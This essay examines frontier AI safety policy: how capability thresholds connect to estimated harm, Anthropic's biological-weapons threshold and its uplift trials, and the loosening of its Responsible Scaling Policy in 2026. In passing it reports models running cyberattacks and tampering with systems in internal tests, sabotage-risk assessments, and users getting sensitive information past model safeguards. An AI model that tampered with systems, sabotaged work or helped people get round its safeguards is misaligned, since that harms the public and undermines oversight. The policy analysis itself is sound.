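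The closest match to Koessler and colleagues' 2024 proposal is *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, which also comes from the research centre GovAI. The paper examines self-spreading programs that destroy data, like NotPetya. It identifies one main obstacle for attackers, which is developing "elite exploits" that work against widely used software without any action by the victim. It then considers what would happen if AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled attackers to develop them.

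In a small survey of cybersecurity experts and strong forecasters, the median estimated chance of at least one worm causing $10 billion or more in damage in 2026 roughly tripled if this capability was widely available. Median expected damage rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars a year. A developer could use this result to justify a specific capability threshold, because it connects one testable ability to an amount of harm. But respondents disagreed about which safeguards and release policies would reduce the risk most, so the survey is less useful for choosing a response.

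Anterola and colleagues attempted the full calculation for cybercrime in July 2026. They estimated that public access to the most capable models would add $67.9 billion in expected damage a year, compared with a reference limit of $1 billion. To stay under the limit, a developer would have to cut attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of what public release allows. The $1 billion comes from California's definition of a catastrophic incident, which applies to a single event, while they added up the damage from many smaller crimes over a year.

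Most of the inputs are their own judgements. They also assume that AI gives defenders no help, although they think defensive AI is most advanced against common crimes such as phishing, which account for about 73% of the estimated damage. Excluding those crimes would still leave about $18 billion in damage, so the conclusion that public access exceeds the limit is more robust than the damage estimate.

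Yet Anterola and colleagues did not derive their proposed capability threshold from this calculation. A model would reach the threshold if it could complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network with a fixed computing budget, which no model had done before 2026. They say this threshold would stand even if the damage estimates changed. That makes it easier to defend and test, but it means the threshold has no fixed relationship to the $1 billion limit.

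A gap therefore remains between the proposal and its use. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), which came out of a workshop on the subject, still describes a "critical need" for methods that connect capabilities to harm. Cybercrime is among the easier cases for such methods because it happens constantly and leaves records. Anterola and colleagues also applied their method to biological weapons and found the evidence too thin to support any numerical threshold.

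## The biological weapons threshold: capability tests and risk estimates

Anthropic had to apply a biological weapons threshold with little evidence. In May 2025, it released Claude Opus 4, then its most capable model, with stricter safeguards than any earlier model because it could not show that Opus 4 was below the threshold. Nine months later, it still could not show that Opus 4 was above the threshold.

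### The wording and the default

The threshold appears in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the version in force at the launch. A model crosses it if it can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The policy gives no number for "significantly". In its tests, Anthropic compared the model's help with what people could do using tools available in 2023.

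A model over the threshold needs the safeguards of AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). To prevent misuse, Anthropic has to build several layers of defence, pay people to attack them, and fix new jailbreaks quickly. It also has to protect the model's weights from criminals, terrorists and most other thieves, but not from governments that specifically target the company. Shortly before the launch, Anthropic dropped the requirement to protect the weights from employees with access to the systems that process them. Anthropic (2026) calls this a minor revision, but the change reduced the safeguards the threshold would require just as a model was approaching it.

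The policy lets Anthropic keep its ordinary safeguards only if it can show that a model is far enough below the threshold. Otherwise, Anthropic must act as though the model had crossed it. According to a footnote, this situation could last for "a substantial period".

This happened with Opus 4. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025) quotes Anthropic's description of the activation as "precautionary and provisional". *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* (Perrigo) called the launch the policy's first real test. The threshold covers four kinds of weapon, but the new misuse measures at first covered only biological weapons, which Anthropic believed accounted for most of the risk.

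### The evidence in May 2025

Anthropic's system card for Opus 4, the report on its tests, describes the uplift trial that most closely matched the wording of the threshold. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, while others could also use a Claude model without its safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans.

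The internet group scored 25% on average and the Opus 4 group 63%, which Anthropic reported as an uplift of 2.53 times. A group using Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model, scored 42%, an uplift of 1.70 times. Anthropic had concluded from its threat analysis that risk would remain acceptable with an uplift of up to 2.8 times, and that an uplift of 5 times or more would add significant risk.

Opus 4's result was therefore within the acceptable range, but Anthropic judged it too close to the limit to rule out that the model had reached the threshold. This was sensible with such small groups, since the uplift would have reached 2.8 times if the internet group had averaged 22.5% instead of 25%. However, every participant made at least one critical error.

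*Claude 4 You Safety and Alignment* points out that no model could have reached the upper cut-off, because five times the control group's 25% is 125%. Anthropic's reply, quoted there, admits that the measure is "a bit weird in the way it caps out". Anthropic's alternative cut-off was a "raw uplift" of 0.8. If that means a gain of 80 percentage points, it was also impossible to reach, since it would have required a score of 105%. With this control group, the trial could show that a model was safe enough but not that it was too dangerous.

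The other tests gave mixed results:

| Test | Cut-off | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Two long virology tasks, done by the model alone | Below 50% rules the threshold out, above 80% rules it in | 83% and 72%, with five attempts at each |
| Virology Capabilities Test | Experts' average of 22.1% | Above the cut-off |
| 33 questions about biological weapons | Match or beat experts on 27 | Beat experts on 17 |
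| Designing virus DNA that gets past order screening | Workable designs that evade several screening methods | No design both worked and evaded screening |

The Virology Capabilities Test was no longer useful for the decision, because an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, had also beaten the experts and Anthropic had released it with ordinary safeguards. Deloitte's biosecurity staff questioned Opus 4 for three days and noted substantially more risk at some stages of acquiring a weapon, but they also saw the model make errors that would have stopped many attackers.

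This was still more direct evidence than other companies had published. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), none of six other developers, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had reported a trial with human participants by July 2025.

### From a good plan to a working virus

A person who writes a good plan may still fail in the laboratory. Biologists rely partly on tacit knowledge, skill gained through practice, such as recognising unhealthy cells by sight. An attacker also has to obtain materials and keep going after repeated failures. Anthropic acknowledged that its written trial left all of this out.

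Tests that a model takes alone can also overstate how much it would help a novice. Experts write the questions in precise technical terms, but a novice may not know what to ask or notice that an answer is wrong.

Anthropic said it did not know how uplift in a test translates into real-world uplift, and that its best estimates came from a probabilistic model. Its capability decision therefore already depended on an estimate of risk, through the cut-offs of 2.8 and 5 times uplift.

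Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that faith in tacit knowledge as a barrier creates a false sense of security. They cite, among other evidence, a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive. His case shows that a determined amateur can master difficult procedures, but it is weaker evidence about making viruses, which requires living cells and different skills.

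### Missing a threshold through weak testing

Testers may conclude that a dangerous model is below the threshold if they put less effort into elicitation than an attacker would. Evaluators call this under-elicitation.

In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that some of its tests had omitted two basic techniques. One was chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to reason step by step before it answers. The other was best-of-N sampling, in which the model attempts a task several times and the testers keep the best result.

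The number of attempts a model is allowed can change the result of a capability test. If a model succeeds at a task in 20% of independent attempts, its chance of at least one success is 67% in five attempts (1 − 0.8^5) and 89% in ten. Under the cut-offs for the virology tasks, its success rate would rule the threshold out with one attempt, leave the matter open with five, and rule it in with ten.

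Counting only a model's best attempt can overstate how much it would help an attacker. Opus 4 averaged 45% on one set of biology questions, but scored 81% when testers counted the best of 30 answers to each question. Anthropic considered the average more realistic for this test because an attacker couldn't check the answers. A best-attempt score would be more relevant to tasks where failure is obvious, such as writing a program that runs.

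Anthropic also disclosed that its tests in one field were not designed to establish the sixfold scaling buffer, the safety margin in its earlier policy that allowed for models becoming more capable as the company scaled them up. The company had relied on observation and rough predictions instead. It also finished one round of tests three days late because it used the time to improve elicitation, and it then extended the interval between rounds from three months to six. Anthropic judged that none of these lapses posed more than minimal risk, but outsiders had little means of checking because it recorded the weaknesses in its elicitation in an internal report.

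The 2025 policy requires testers to use models without safety training and to consider what a realistic attacker could achieve with fine-tuning and expert prompts. Even these tests may not reveal a model's best performance. On one of the virology tasks, the finished versions of the Claude models outscored the versions that Anthropic had trained not to refuse.

### Novices in a real laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI helps beginners do physical laboratory work. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to have access to AI models and the internet and 76 to have access to the internet only. Over eight weeks in summer 2025, participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions.

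The AI group could use any current model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, with safety filters off. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 became available during the last weeks.

The tasks followed the main steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus not known to cause disease. Participants had to keep human cells alive through three rounds of growth, assemble pieces of DNA, and produce the virus. They received goals but no instructions, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The assessors did not know which group had produced each sample.

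Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed all three tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The AI group did better at growing cells, with a success rate of 69% compared with 55% for the internet group, but the difference was just short of statistically significant. The AI group also got further on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In a later analysis that pooled all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

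The models gave useful instructions for growing cells but often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and chemicals for the assembly task. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Some participants also made limited use of the AI, and 40% of the group with AI access never showed a model a photograph of their work.

The top of that range is below 2.8 times, Anthropic's limit for acceptable risk. The trial can also be compared with Righetti's proposed threshold, which is met if AI help enables an additional 10% of science graduates to make influenza virus. A simple calculation from the number of participants in each group who completed all three tasks gives a difference between the groups of about −9 to 6 percentage points (95% range). The models of mid-2025 therefore seem to have been below both thresholds.

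That conclusion holds only for people like these participants under these conditions. The trial made the work easier than a real attack by supplying a laboratory and splitting the process into separate tasks, but it also limited participants to eight weeks. So few people completed the three tasks that the researchers had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as an estimate of the worst case, because skilled users or better tools could get more out of the models.

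The result also came late, in February 2026, after Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. A company can't wait for an eight-week trial and months of analysis before every release, so the best evidence will usually concern models that most people have stopped using.

Models of the same generation helped far more with work on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 novices on problems that took up to 13 hours. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. The models often scored even higher working alone, so the novices were not using them to full effect. Nearly 90% of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

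If a developer applied Anthropic's cut-offs to both studies, the computer result of 4.16 would fall in the uncertain zone between 2.8 and 5, while the laboratory estimate of 1.4 would be well within the acceptable range. The laboratory result fits the threshold's wording better, since the threshold concerns people who actually obtain and use a weapon. But the computer study is a better measure of the models' knowledge, and novices may become better at using that knowledge.

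### What experts expected

Estimates of the resulting harm come mainly from the Forecasting Research Institute. In its 2025 study, the median expert estimated a 0.3% yearly risk of a large human-caused epidemic, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team on the Virology Capabilities Test. The experts also expected safeguards to undo most of that increase.

The respondents badly misjudged the timing. Williams and colleagues asked about 13 capabilities, and most experts expected them to arrive between 2030 and 2040. Within months of the survey, o3 had matched the top virologists, which was one of the 13, and AI had probably reached another, strong performance on long questions about creating biological threats.

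Read literally, the survey implies that the yearly risk was then already about 1.5%. But Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that when the institute surveyed 77 experts and forecasters after o3's result, their median estimate was again 0.3%. The respondents differed between the two surveys, and the later question also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. Still, the second median does not show the fivefold increase that the first group had predicted. Perhaps the first group assumed that an AI that could beat virologists on a test would be equally useful in a laboratory.

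Estimates varied widely around the median. A quarter of the later respondents put the risk at 0.005% or less, and a quarter put it at 1% or more. For an epidemic that kills 100,000 people, those figures correspond to 5 and 1,000 expected deaths a year.

This group also predicted the results of the laboratory trial. Their median forecast was that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the three tasks. Virologists were furthest off, at 30% and 40%, while the forecasters with strong track records came closest, at 8% and 16%. Experts thus overestimated how much AI would help a beginner, after earlier underestimating how soon it would pass a difficult test.

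Of the 65 people who answered again after learning the results, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Asked to imagine a future trial in which 25% succeeded with AI and 5% without it, they gave a median risk of 0.7%. They therefore judged that a fivefold increase in laboratory success would roughly double the risk of an epidemic.

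### Newer models and a gap in the safeguards

Anthropic's 2026 policy rewrite introduced its current threshold for known weapons, CB-1. The threshold keeps the phrase "significantly help" but covers only chemical and biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. *CB Threat Models*, a set of notes on the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, records that the model had probably crossed CB-1. Anthropic called the remaining catastrophic risk very low but "not negligible".

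A higher threshold, CB-2, concerns help with novel weapons. In its system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic judged the model to be below CB-2 but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic also judged the later Mythos 5.1 to be below CB-2. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* objects that this finding may depend on fewer than ten experts, with only three assessing help with chemical weapons.

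Until its wording changed in May 2026, CB-2 applied to a model that could "significantly help" attackers. It now applies to one that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. In its August 2026 risk report, the company acknowledges that its models may give relevant attackers significant uplift but places the models below the new threshold, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Under the old wording, the same evidence could have put the models above the threshold.

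The report also revealed that the filters against biological weapons that Anthropic had introduced with ASL-3 were off for about 50,000 people from May 2025 to April 2026. These people, mostly contractors, rated and tested models and generated some 133 million exchanges. The setting that disabled the filters also disabled logging. Many of the firms that supplied the contractors could not have screened out even an attacker with basic skills.

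Anthropic later had a model search the transcripts. The model flagged 1,197 as high-risk, nearly all from the company's own staff or from deliberate safety testing. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic had not considered this route in its February 2026 risk report, and has since raised its assessment of the risk at that time from "very low" to "low".

Some customers have also tried to use the models for biological weapons work. *AI has been misused for biological weapons research, surveillance and cyber attacks* (Combs, 2026) describes a September report in which Anthropic disclosed uses of Claude "that could support biological weapons development". Such cases help estimate how many people try, a part of the risk estimate that no capability test can measure.

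### The grey zone

Holden Karnofsky, who helped devise this kind of safety policy in 2023 and later led Anthropic's rewrite, uses the term "grey zone" for a period in which a company can no longer make a good case that risk is low but can't make a convincing case that it is high. He gives Opus 4 as his example. He now thinks it was a mistake to expect models to visibly cross a single line.

It is often unclear whether a model's biological risk is low or high, because the two claims need different evidence. To show that risk is low, a developer has to rule out every serious route to a weapon, including routes that depend on better prompting or future tools. Showing that risk is high requires evidence that novices can do the work with a model's help, but no responsible researcher will ask them to make a dangerous pathogen. Meanwhile, models reach the top scores on the easier tests, which then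 can't measure further improvement.

Anthropic's capability trigger worked fairly well in 2025 because the company had decided in advance what to do if the tests were inconclusive. If the policy had required proof that Opus 4 was over the threshold, Anthropic would probably have kept its ordinary safeguards. Karnofsky believes the policy led Anthropic to build stronger defences against jailbreaks than it otherwise would have, although he is unsure whether they were worth the effort.

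A risk trigger could use the same default. Suppose the limit on the yearly chance of an epidemic were 0.5%. The median estimate of 0.3% is below that limit, but the most worried quarter of respondents estimated 1% or more. The rule would trigger safeguards as early as Anthropic's policy did if it required the developer to satisfy those respondents too, but not if it used the median.

Capability tests are still better for deciding when to turn on safeguards. A developer can run most of them on each new model within weeks, and they distinguished Opus 4 from Sonnet 4. The epidemic forecasts fell only from 0.3% to 0.2% after the largest laboratory trial so far, so they would rarely distinguish one model from the next.

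The default works less well when the required response is very disruptive. Anthropic could accept filters on a narrow set of biological questions even if they later proved unnecessary. But if failing to rule out a capability meant halting development, its staff would be under strong pressure to declare it ruled out.

The risk estimates are more useful here because they help in judging how large a response is justified. In the hypothetical trial, the respondents' estimate rose from 0.3% to 0.7%, which amounts to 400 additional expected deaths a year if the epidemic kills 100,000 people, and more if it is worse. That would easily justify the filters. Whether it would justify halting development depends on how much worse an epidemic could be and on what people would lose from the halt.

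## Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its safety policy

Until February 2026, Anthropic promised to hold back a model and pause training if the model crossed a capability threshold and the company couldn't supply the matching safeguards. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy dropped that promise. The thresholds remain, mainly as recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic's own duties are now largely to publish its safety goals and risk assessments.

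### What a crossed threshold used to require

Under the 2025 policy, if Anthropic couldn't put the ASL-3 safeguards in place immediately, it could use quicker measures that gave the same assurance, such as switching users to a weaker model for one subject. If those failed, it would withdraw the model from use or, if it couldn't secure the weights, delete them. It would also pause training of any model at least as capable until its security was good enough. Anthropic expected to need these stronger restrictions only rarely.

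A footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its own requirements if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards, or was about to, and this posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic would then acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act. The original 2023 policy had only a narrower exception for an "extreme emergency", according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis on GovAI's research blog.

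Anthropic had never fully defined the safeguards for its higher thresholds, so its promise to pause depended partly on a standard it had not yet written. It expected the safeguards to include security against state-backed theft and planned to add the details later.

### What it requires now

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, sets out four thresholds in a table with three columns. This is the row for known chemical and biological weapons, in shortened form:

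| Capability threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the whole industry |
|---|---|---|
| A model can significantly help people with basic technical training to obtain and use chemical or biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage | Maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections, including filters, access controls, searches for jailbreaks and security measures | Make a strong argument that use of the model, or theft of its weights, will not make individuals and small teams significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm |

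The first column is a capability threshold, and the last is in effect a limit on added risk, though without a number. Anthropic expects to meet the industry recommendation in this row but doesn't guarantee it.

The gap between what Anthropic recommends for the industry and what it plans to do itself is wider for novel weapons. It recommends that the industry adopt security meant to stop state-level thieves, roughly equal to level 4 on a RAND security scale. Anthropic itself plans to extend protections of ASL-3 strength to more uses of its models and to advise policymakers on detecting such threats.

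Anthropic must also publish a risk report every three to six months. Each report has to assess the risk that remains after safeguards, discuss whether models have crossed the thresholds, and explain why the benefits justify the risk. The reports cover some models that the company uses only internally.

Anthropic sets out its safety goals in a separate roadmap. It describes them as public goals, not hard commitments, and says it will try not to weaken a goal simply because it can't meet it. One goal was to find jailbreaks of its chemical and biological weapons filters at least as well as all the participants in its bounty programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company met this goal on 6 October, almost three months early.

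Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. One is when it is close to building a model above the AI research threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same. The other is when every competitor at that level has strong safeguards and Anthropic has not yet matched them. It makes no such promise if a close rival has weak safeguards. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic used to start with demanding safeguards that it could lower if others didn't adopt them, and now starts with weaker ones that it will strengthen if others do or if it has a clear lead.

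### Why Anthropic changed the rule

Anthropic mainly argues that one developer can't control the total risk. If Anthropic paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and it would lose its ability to do safety research on the most capable models. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*.

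This is a good argument against an unconditional pause, but the old footnote already dealt with reckless competitors. It let Anthropic relax its safeguards only after another developer had passed a threshold or was about to. The new policy lets Anthropic cross a threshold first, and the company acknowledges that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen".

Anthropic also argues that the next safeguards were not achievable. In its February announcement, it cites RAND's judgement that level 5 security, meant to stop the most capable states, is "currently not possible". Anthropic now recommends the level below that to the industry. But Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, sees no plausible way to stop state-backed thieves within about two years without pausing or nearly pausing development. Anthropic could have defined the next level so that it was easy to meet, but says it chose not to because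 that would have undermined the policy's purpose.

The last reason is that thresholds proved ambiguous. Anthropic had hoped that crossing one would help persuade governments and other companies to act. But it spent months unsure whether its model had crossed the threshold for biological weapons, and that uncertainty made it hard to convince others of the danger.

### The pressure to find nothing

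Karnofsky also gives a reason internal to the company. Declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have been extremely damaging, because the policy would then have required a pause or slowdown. He says he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked the relevant capabilities, or that safeguards were on track, though he doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable decisions as a result.

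Karnofsky had argued for the rewrite for about a year, so he had a reason to emphasise the old policy's faults. Still, the admission is awkward for a company's own policy adviser, and the incentive he describes doesn't depend on anything specific to Anthropic.

Imagine a company that considers only its own costs. It will act on a threshold if

p × H > C

Here p is the probability that the model has the dangerous capability, H is the company's loss if the model has it and the company fails to act, and C is the cost of the required response. Suppose H is $10 billion. If the response is a filter that costs $100 million, the company will act once p exceeds 1%. If the response is a pause that costs $8 billion, it will wait until p exceeds 80%. If the pause costs $12 billion, the company will not pause even if it is certain that the model has the capability.

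The calculation leaves out harm to everyone else. If total harm would be $100 billion and the pause would cost society the same $8 billion, pausing would be worthwhile for society once p exceeded 8%. If p were between 8% and 80%, pausing would be in the public's interest but not the company's.

This can affect the result without anyone lying. When tests are ambiguous, staff decide which ones matter most, how to read a borderline score, and whether to collect more evidence first. They can also reasonably want stronger evidence for a pause than for a filter. The problem arises when a company reports that judgement as a finding about the model. An outsider who hears that a model is "below the threshold" can't tell whether the tests were reassuring or the company was unwilling to accept the consequences of crossing it.

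Anthropic's record fits this pattern, though it doesn't prove it. The company accepted filters for Opus 4 when its tests were inconclusive. In February 2026, two weeks before the rewrite, it judged Claude Opus 4.6 to be below the lower of its two AI research thresholds, but admitted that this judgment relied on assessments "more subjective than we would like". It still published a report on the model's sabotage risk, which was much of what crossing the threshold would have required.

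*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Anthropic told investors it had met its redefined AI research threshold, a finding it based on expected progress. By then, meeting the threshold no longer implied a general pause. But Anthropic's models had also improved a great deal since February, so the lighter consequence may have had little influence on the finding.

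### Whether risk reports remove the pressure

A risk report can't block a release, whatever its findings. Karnofsky considers this an advantage, because staff can describe the risk honestly without triggering a consequence they think is unreasonable.

Some evidence supports him. In an August 2026 report, Anthropic disclosed the lapse in its biological weapons filters and raised its assessment of the earlier risk. In the same report, it raised its rating of the risk of models tampering with an organisation's systems from "very low" to "low", according to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026). The company cited recent security incidents, including cyberattacks that three of its models had carried out during internal tests.

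Under the new policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether to release a model. They judge whether the risk assessment is adequate and whether the benefits justify the risk. The company used to have discretion over whether a model had crossed a threshold, and now has discretion over how much risk is acceptable, with no numerical limit. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) states its main conclusions about misaligned models in phrases such as "low" and "very unlikely", so readers cannot be sure how much worse the risk would have to be before the company stopped.

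The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects, in the second part of a review of the new policy, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, that Anthropic promises a strong argument for safety and then decides for itself whether the argument is strong. Mowshowitz agreed with the company's first risk report that sabotage by Opus 4.6 was unlikely to cause a catastrophe. But the best evidence was that the model wasn't capable enough to cause one, and that evidence will weaken as models improve. Mowshowitz doubts that Anthropic will stop believing its own arguments when they no longer convince outsiders.

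The old incentive also remains on a smaller scale. If Anthropic justifies a decision largely by comparing its models with riskier ones elsewhere, the risk report must be approved by its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that oversees the company's mission. Executives who wanted to avoid this approval could play down how much the comparison mattered.

Outside review depends on similar judgements. It is compulsory only if a report covers a model above the AI research threshold and is so heavily redacted that readers can't meaningfully assess its conclusions. Anthropic has less incentive to avoid this trigger, because a review is far less of a burden than a pause. The board or the trust can declare a report significantly redacted even if the executives disagree, and the trust can request a review at any time. At least 200 employees must receive the full report, and they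 can object if the public version leaves out too much.

The company could still lose customers, investors or permission to operate over a frank report, so publishing doesn't remove all the pressure. Letting someone with no stake in the release judge the argument would be a stronger remedy. Anthropic agrees in principle, writing that third parties should ideally decide which developers have to argue that their systems are safe, and which arguments are good enough.

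### How the thresholds and safeguards moved

Anthropic revised its policy eight times between October 2024 and July 2026. A revision is a clarification if every model that would have triggered a duty before still triggers the same one. If some models escape a duty, or the duty becomes lighter, it is a loosening. The main changes outside the AI research and misalignment thresholds look like this:

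| Version | Change | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | A model's ability to copy itself and survive unaided leads to more testing, and no longer automatically to stricter safeguards | Looser |
| 2.0, October 2024 | Anthropic must argue that a model is well below each threshold, but no longer has to use tests chosen in advance | Mixed |
| 2.1, March 2025 | New threshold for help to state weapons programmes | Stricter |
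| 2.1, March 2025 | No promise to define tests for the next safety level before reaching the current one | Looser |
| 2.2, May 2025 | Required security no longer covers employees with access to the systems that process the weights | Looser |
| 3.0, February 2026 | No general promise to pause, and no threshold for nuclear or radiological weapons | Looser |
| 3.1, April 2026 | Confirms that Anthropic may pause even when the policy doesn't require it | Clarification |
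| 3.2, April 2026 | The trust may request outside review and must approve the reviewers | Stricter |
| 3.3, May 2026 | New definition of the novel weapons threshold | Mixed |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Anthropic must disclose that it has made redactions, but fewer employees are entitled to the full report | Mixed |

The May 2026 change is the hardest to classify because Anthropic raised the bar for the model's ability but lowered the bar for harm. The model must now be able to substitute for scarce experts, whereas significant help was enough before. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) required the weapons to be capable of far more damage than COVID-19, but now their consequences need only be comparable. A model that greatly speeds up an expert team without replacing any specialist could therefore cross the old threshold but not the new one. A model that replaces a specialist in making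 a weapon about as harmful as COVID-19 would cross only the new one. In the changelog, Anthropic says only that the revision will "better track the threat model of concern".

Anthropic gives reasons for most of the loosening, and some are good. For example, it concluded that models with the level of self-replication ability it first had in mind didn't need ASL-3 safeguards. Its reason for excluding some employees from the security standard is weaker. It argued that few employees could steal a model, and that large numbers of would-be attackers were more likely to get unfiltered access through a jailbreak than through theft. But one employee who leaked the weights could give everyone an unfiltered copy.

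The timing supports a less charitable reading. In March 2025, Anthropic dropped its promise to define the next level's tests, which would have been due when it activated ASL-3 that May. Then, in May, it narrowed the security standard just before Opus 4 needed it. But people often notice a rule's faults only when they have to apply it, so the timing alone doesn't establish the motive. Anthropic also publishes old versions of the policy and a changelog, which is how outsiders can tell that the rules have changed.

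### Broken promises and Anthropic's replies

Mowshowitz's main complaint, in the first part of his review, is that people relied on the old policy when deciding whether to support Anthropic or work there. In an earlier online argument, the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger told a critic that the conditions for a pause were "very clear". Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, recalls Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Some said Anthropic was ready to pause if it couldn't protect its models from state-backed hackers.

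Hubinger replies that he meant only that the policy was clear about where the lines were, not that they would never move. Karnofsky points out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, but accepts that the company is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. The old text supports both sides to some extent. It included an exception for reckless competitors, but few readers would have concluded that Anthropic could drop the commitment before that exception applied.

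Mowshowitz and Habryka don't think Anthropic should have kept the policy just because it had promised to. Habryka calls the old version "obviously unworkable", and Mowshowitz thinks it better to announce the change early than to break the promise quietly later. But they argue that Anthropic should lose trust for making the change. Mowshowitz has promised to admit he was wrong if the company ever accepts a long and costly pause.

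Sam Bowman, another Anthropic researcher, answers that the company misjudged how willing governments and competitors would be to cooperate. He thinks the new commitments still matter because they include more transparency that outsiders can verify.

Williams and Freund at first viewed the rewrite negatively but became more positive. They already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company wouldn't keep. If Anthropic had left the promise in its policy and relied on the exception, it would have had a reason to understate how much risk its own models added. Williams and Freund also value the rewrite's coverage of internal models and note that Anthropic kept its existing safeguards.

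But Williams and Freund think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Other companies might also copy the weaker commitments but not the reports. Williams and Freund suggest some fairly undemanding promises that Anthropic could still have made, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals and board approval for releasing models above a certain capability level.

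The criticism grew as Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public. A public statement on 18 November 2026 called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of racing to build the self-improving AI that it warns about. Its organisers also cited the loss of the pause commitment. The Future of Life Institute and its chair, Max Tegmark, criticised the company over the same race, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026). By 24 November, more than 1,000 people had signed the statement, including safety researchers and people who want AI to advance faster, so the signatories probably disagree on what Anthropic should do instead.

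Anthropic's chief executive set out his own position that month, though not explicitly in reply. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the size of the risk depends on how developers build AI and how societies govern it, including whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold back a model when something looks wrong. The essay proposes principles for legislation, which partly answers Williams and Freund's criticism that a company blaming a collective problem should push harder for regulation. Until such a law exists, whether Anthropic holds back a model will depend mostly on its own willingness.

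## The AI research threshold and what outsiders could verify

Anthropic's policy also has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. If models do much of the work of building their successors, each generation may arrive faster than the last, leaving developers and governments less time to find dangerous abilities and prepare for them. This harm is indirect, so it is hard to express in expected deaths. The capability is also harder to test than the ability to help with a weapon, because it affects the pace of a whole company.

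### From replacing a researcher to doubling the pace

In 2025 Anthropic had two AI research thresholds. A model crossed the lower one if it could fully automate the work of a junior remote researcher. It crossed the higher one if it could dramatically accelerate progress, which Anthropic defined as achieving in one year what would take two years at the average rate of 2018 to 2024. By April 2026 Anthropic described the danger as AI that can "fully automate, or otherwise dramatically accelerate" the work of top research teams in fields such as energy, weapons and AI itself, according to *Autonomy Threat Models*, a set of notes on the system card for Claude Mythos Preview.

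Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises the two conditions in the version that took effect in July 2026. Anthropic must observe or expect that its models' overall capabilities are improving at twice the fastest rate they sustained before AI contributed much to the research. It must also be plausible that the cause is AI automation rather than, for example, faster growth in computing power.

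"Twice as fast" means achieving two ordinary years' growth in effective compute in one year. Effective compute combines the computation used in training with improvements in how efficiently developers use it. In the policy's example, effective compute grows 9-fold in an ordinary year, so doubling the pace would require an 81-fold increase (9 × 9) in one year. An 18-fold increase, although twice 9, would be only about 1.3 times the ordinary pace.

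A model could meet either the lower 2025 threshold or the current one without meeting the other. If it writes code quickly but needs a person to choose the experiments, it might double a company's pace without replacing anyone. Another model might be able to replace every junior researcher but hardly change the pace, because a lack of chips was holding up all the experiments.

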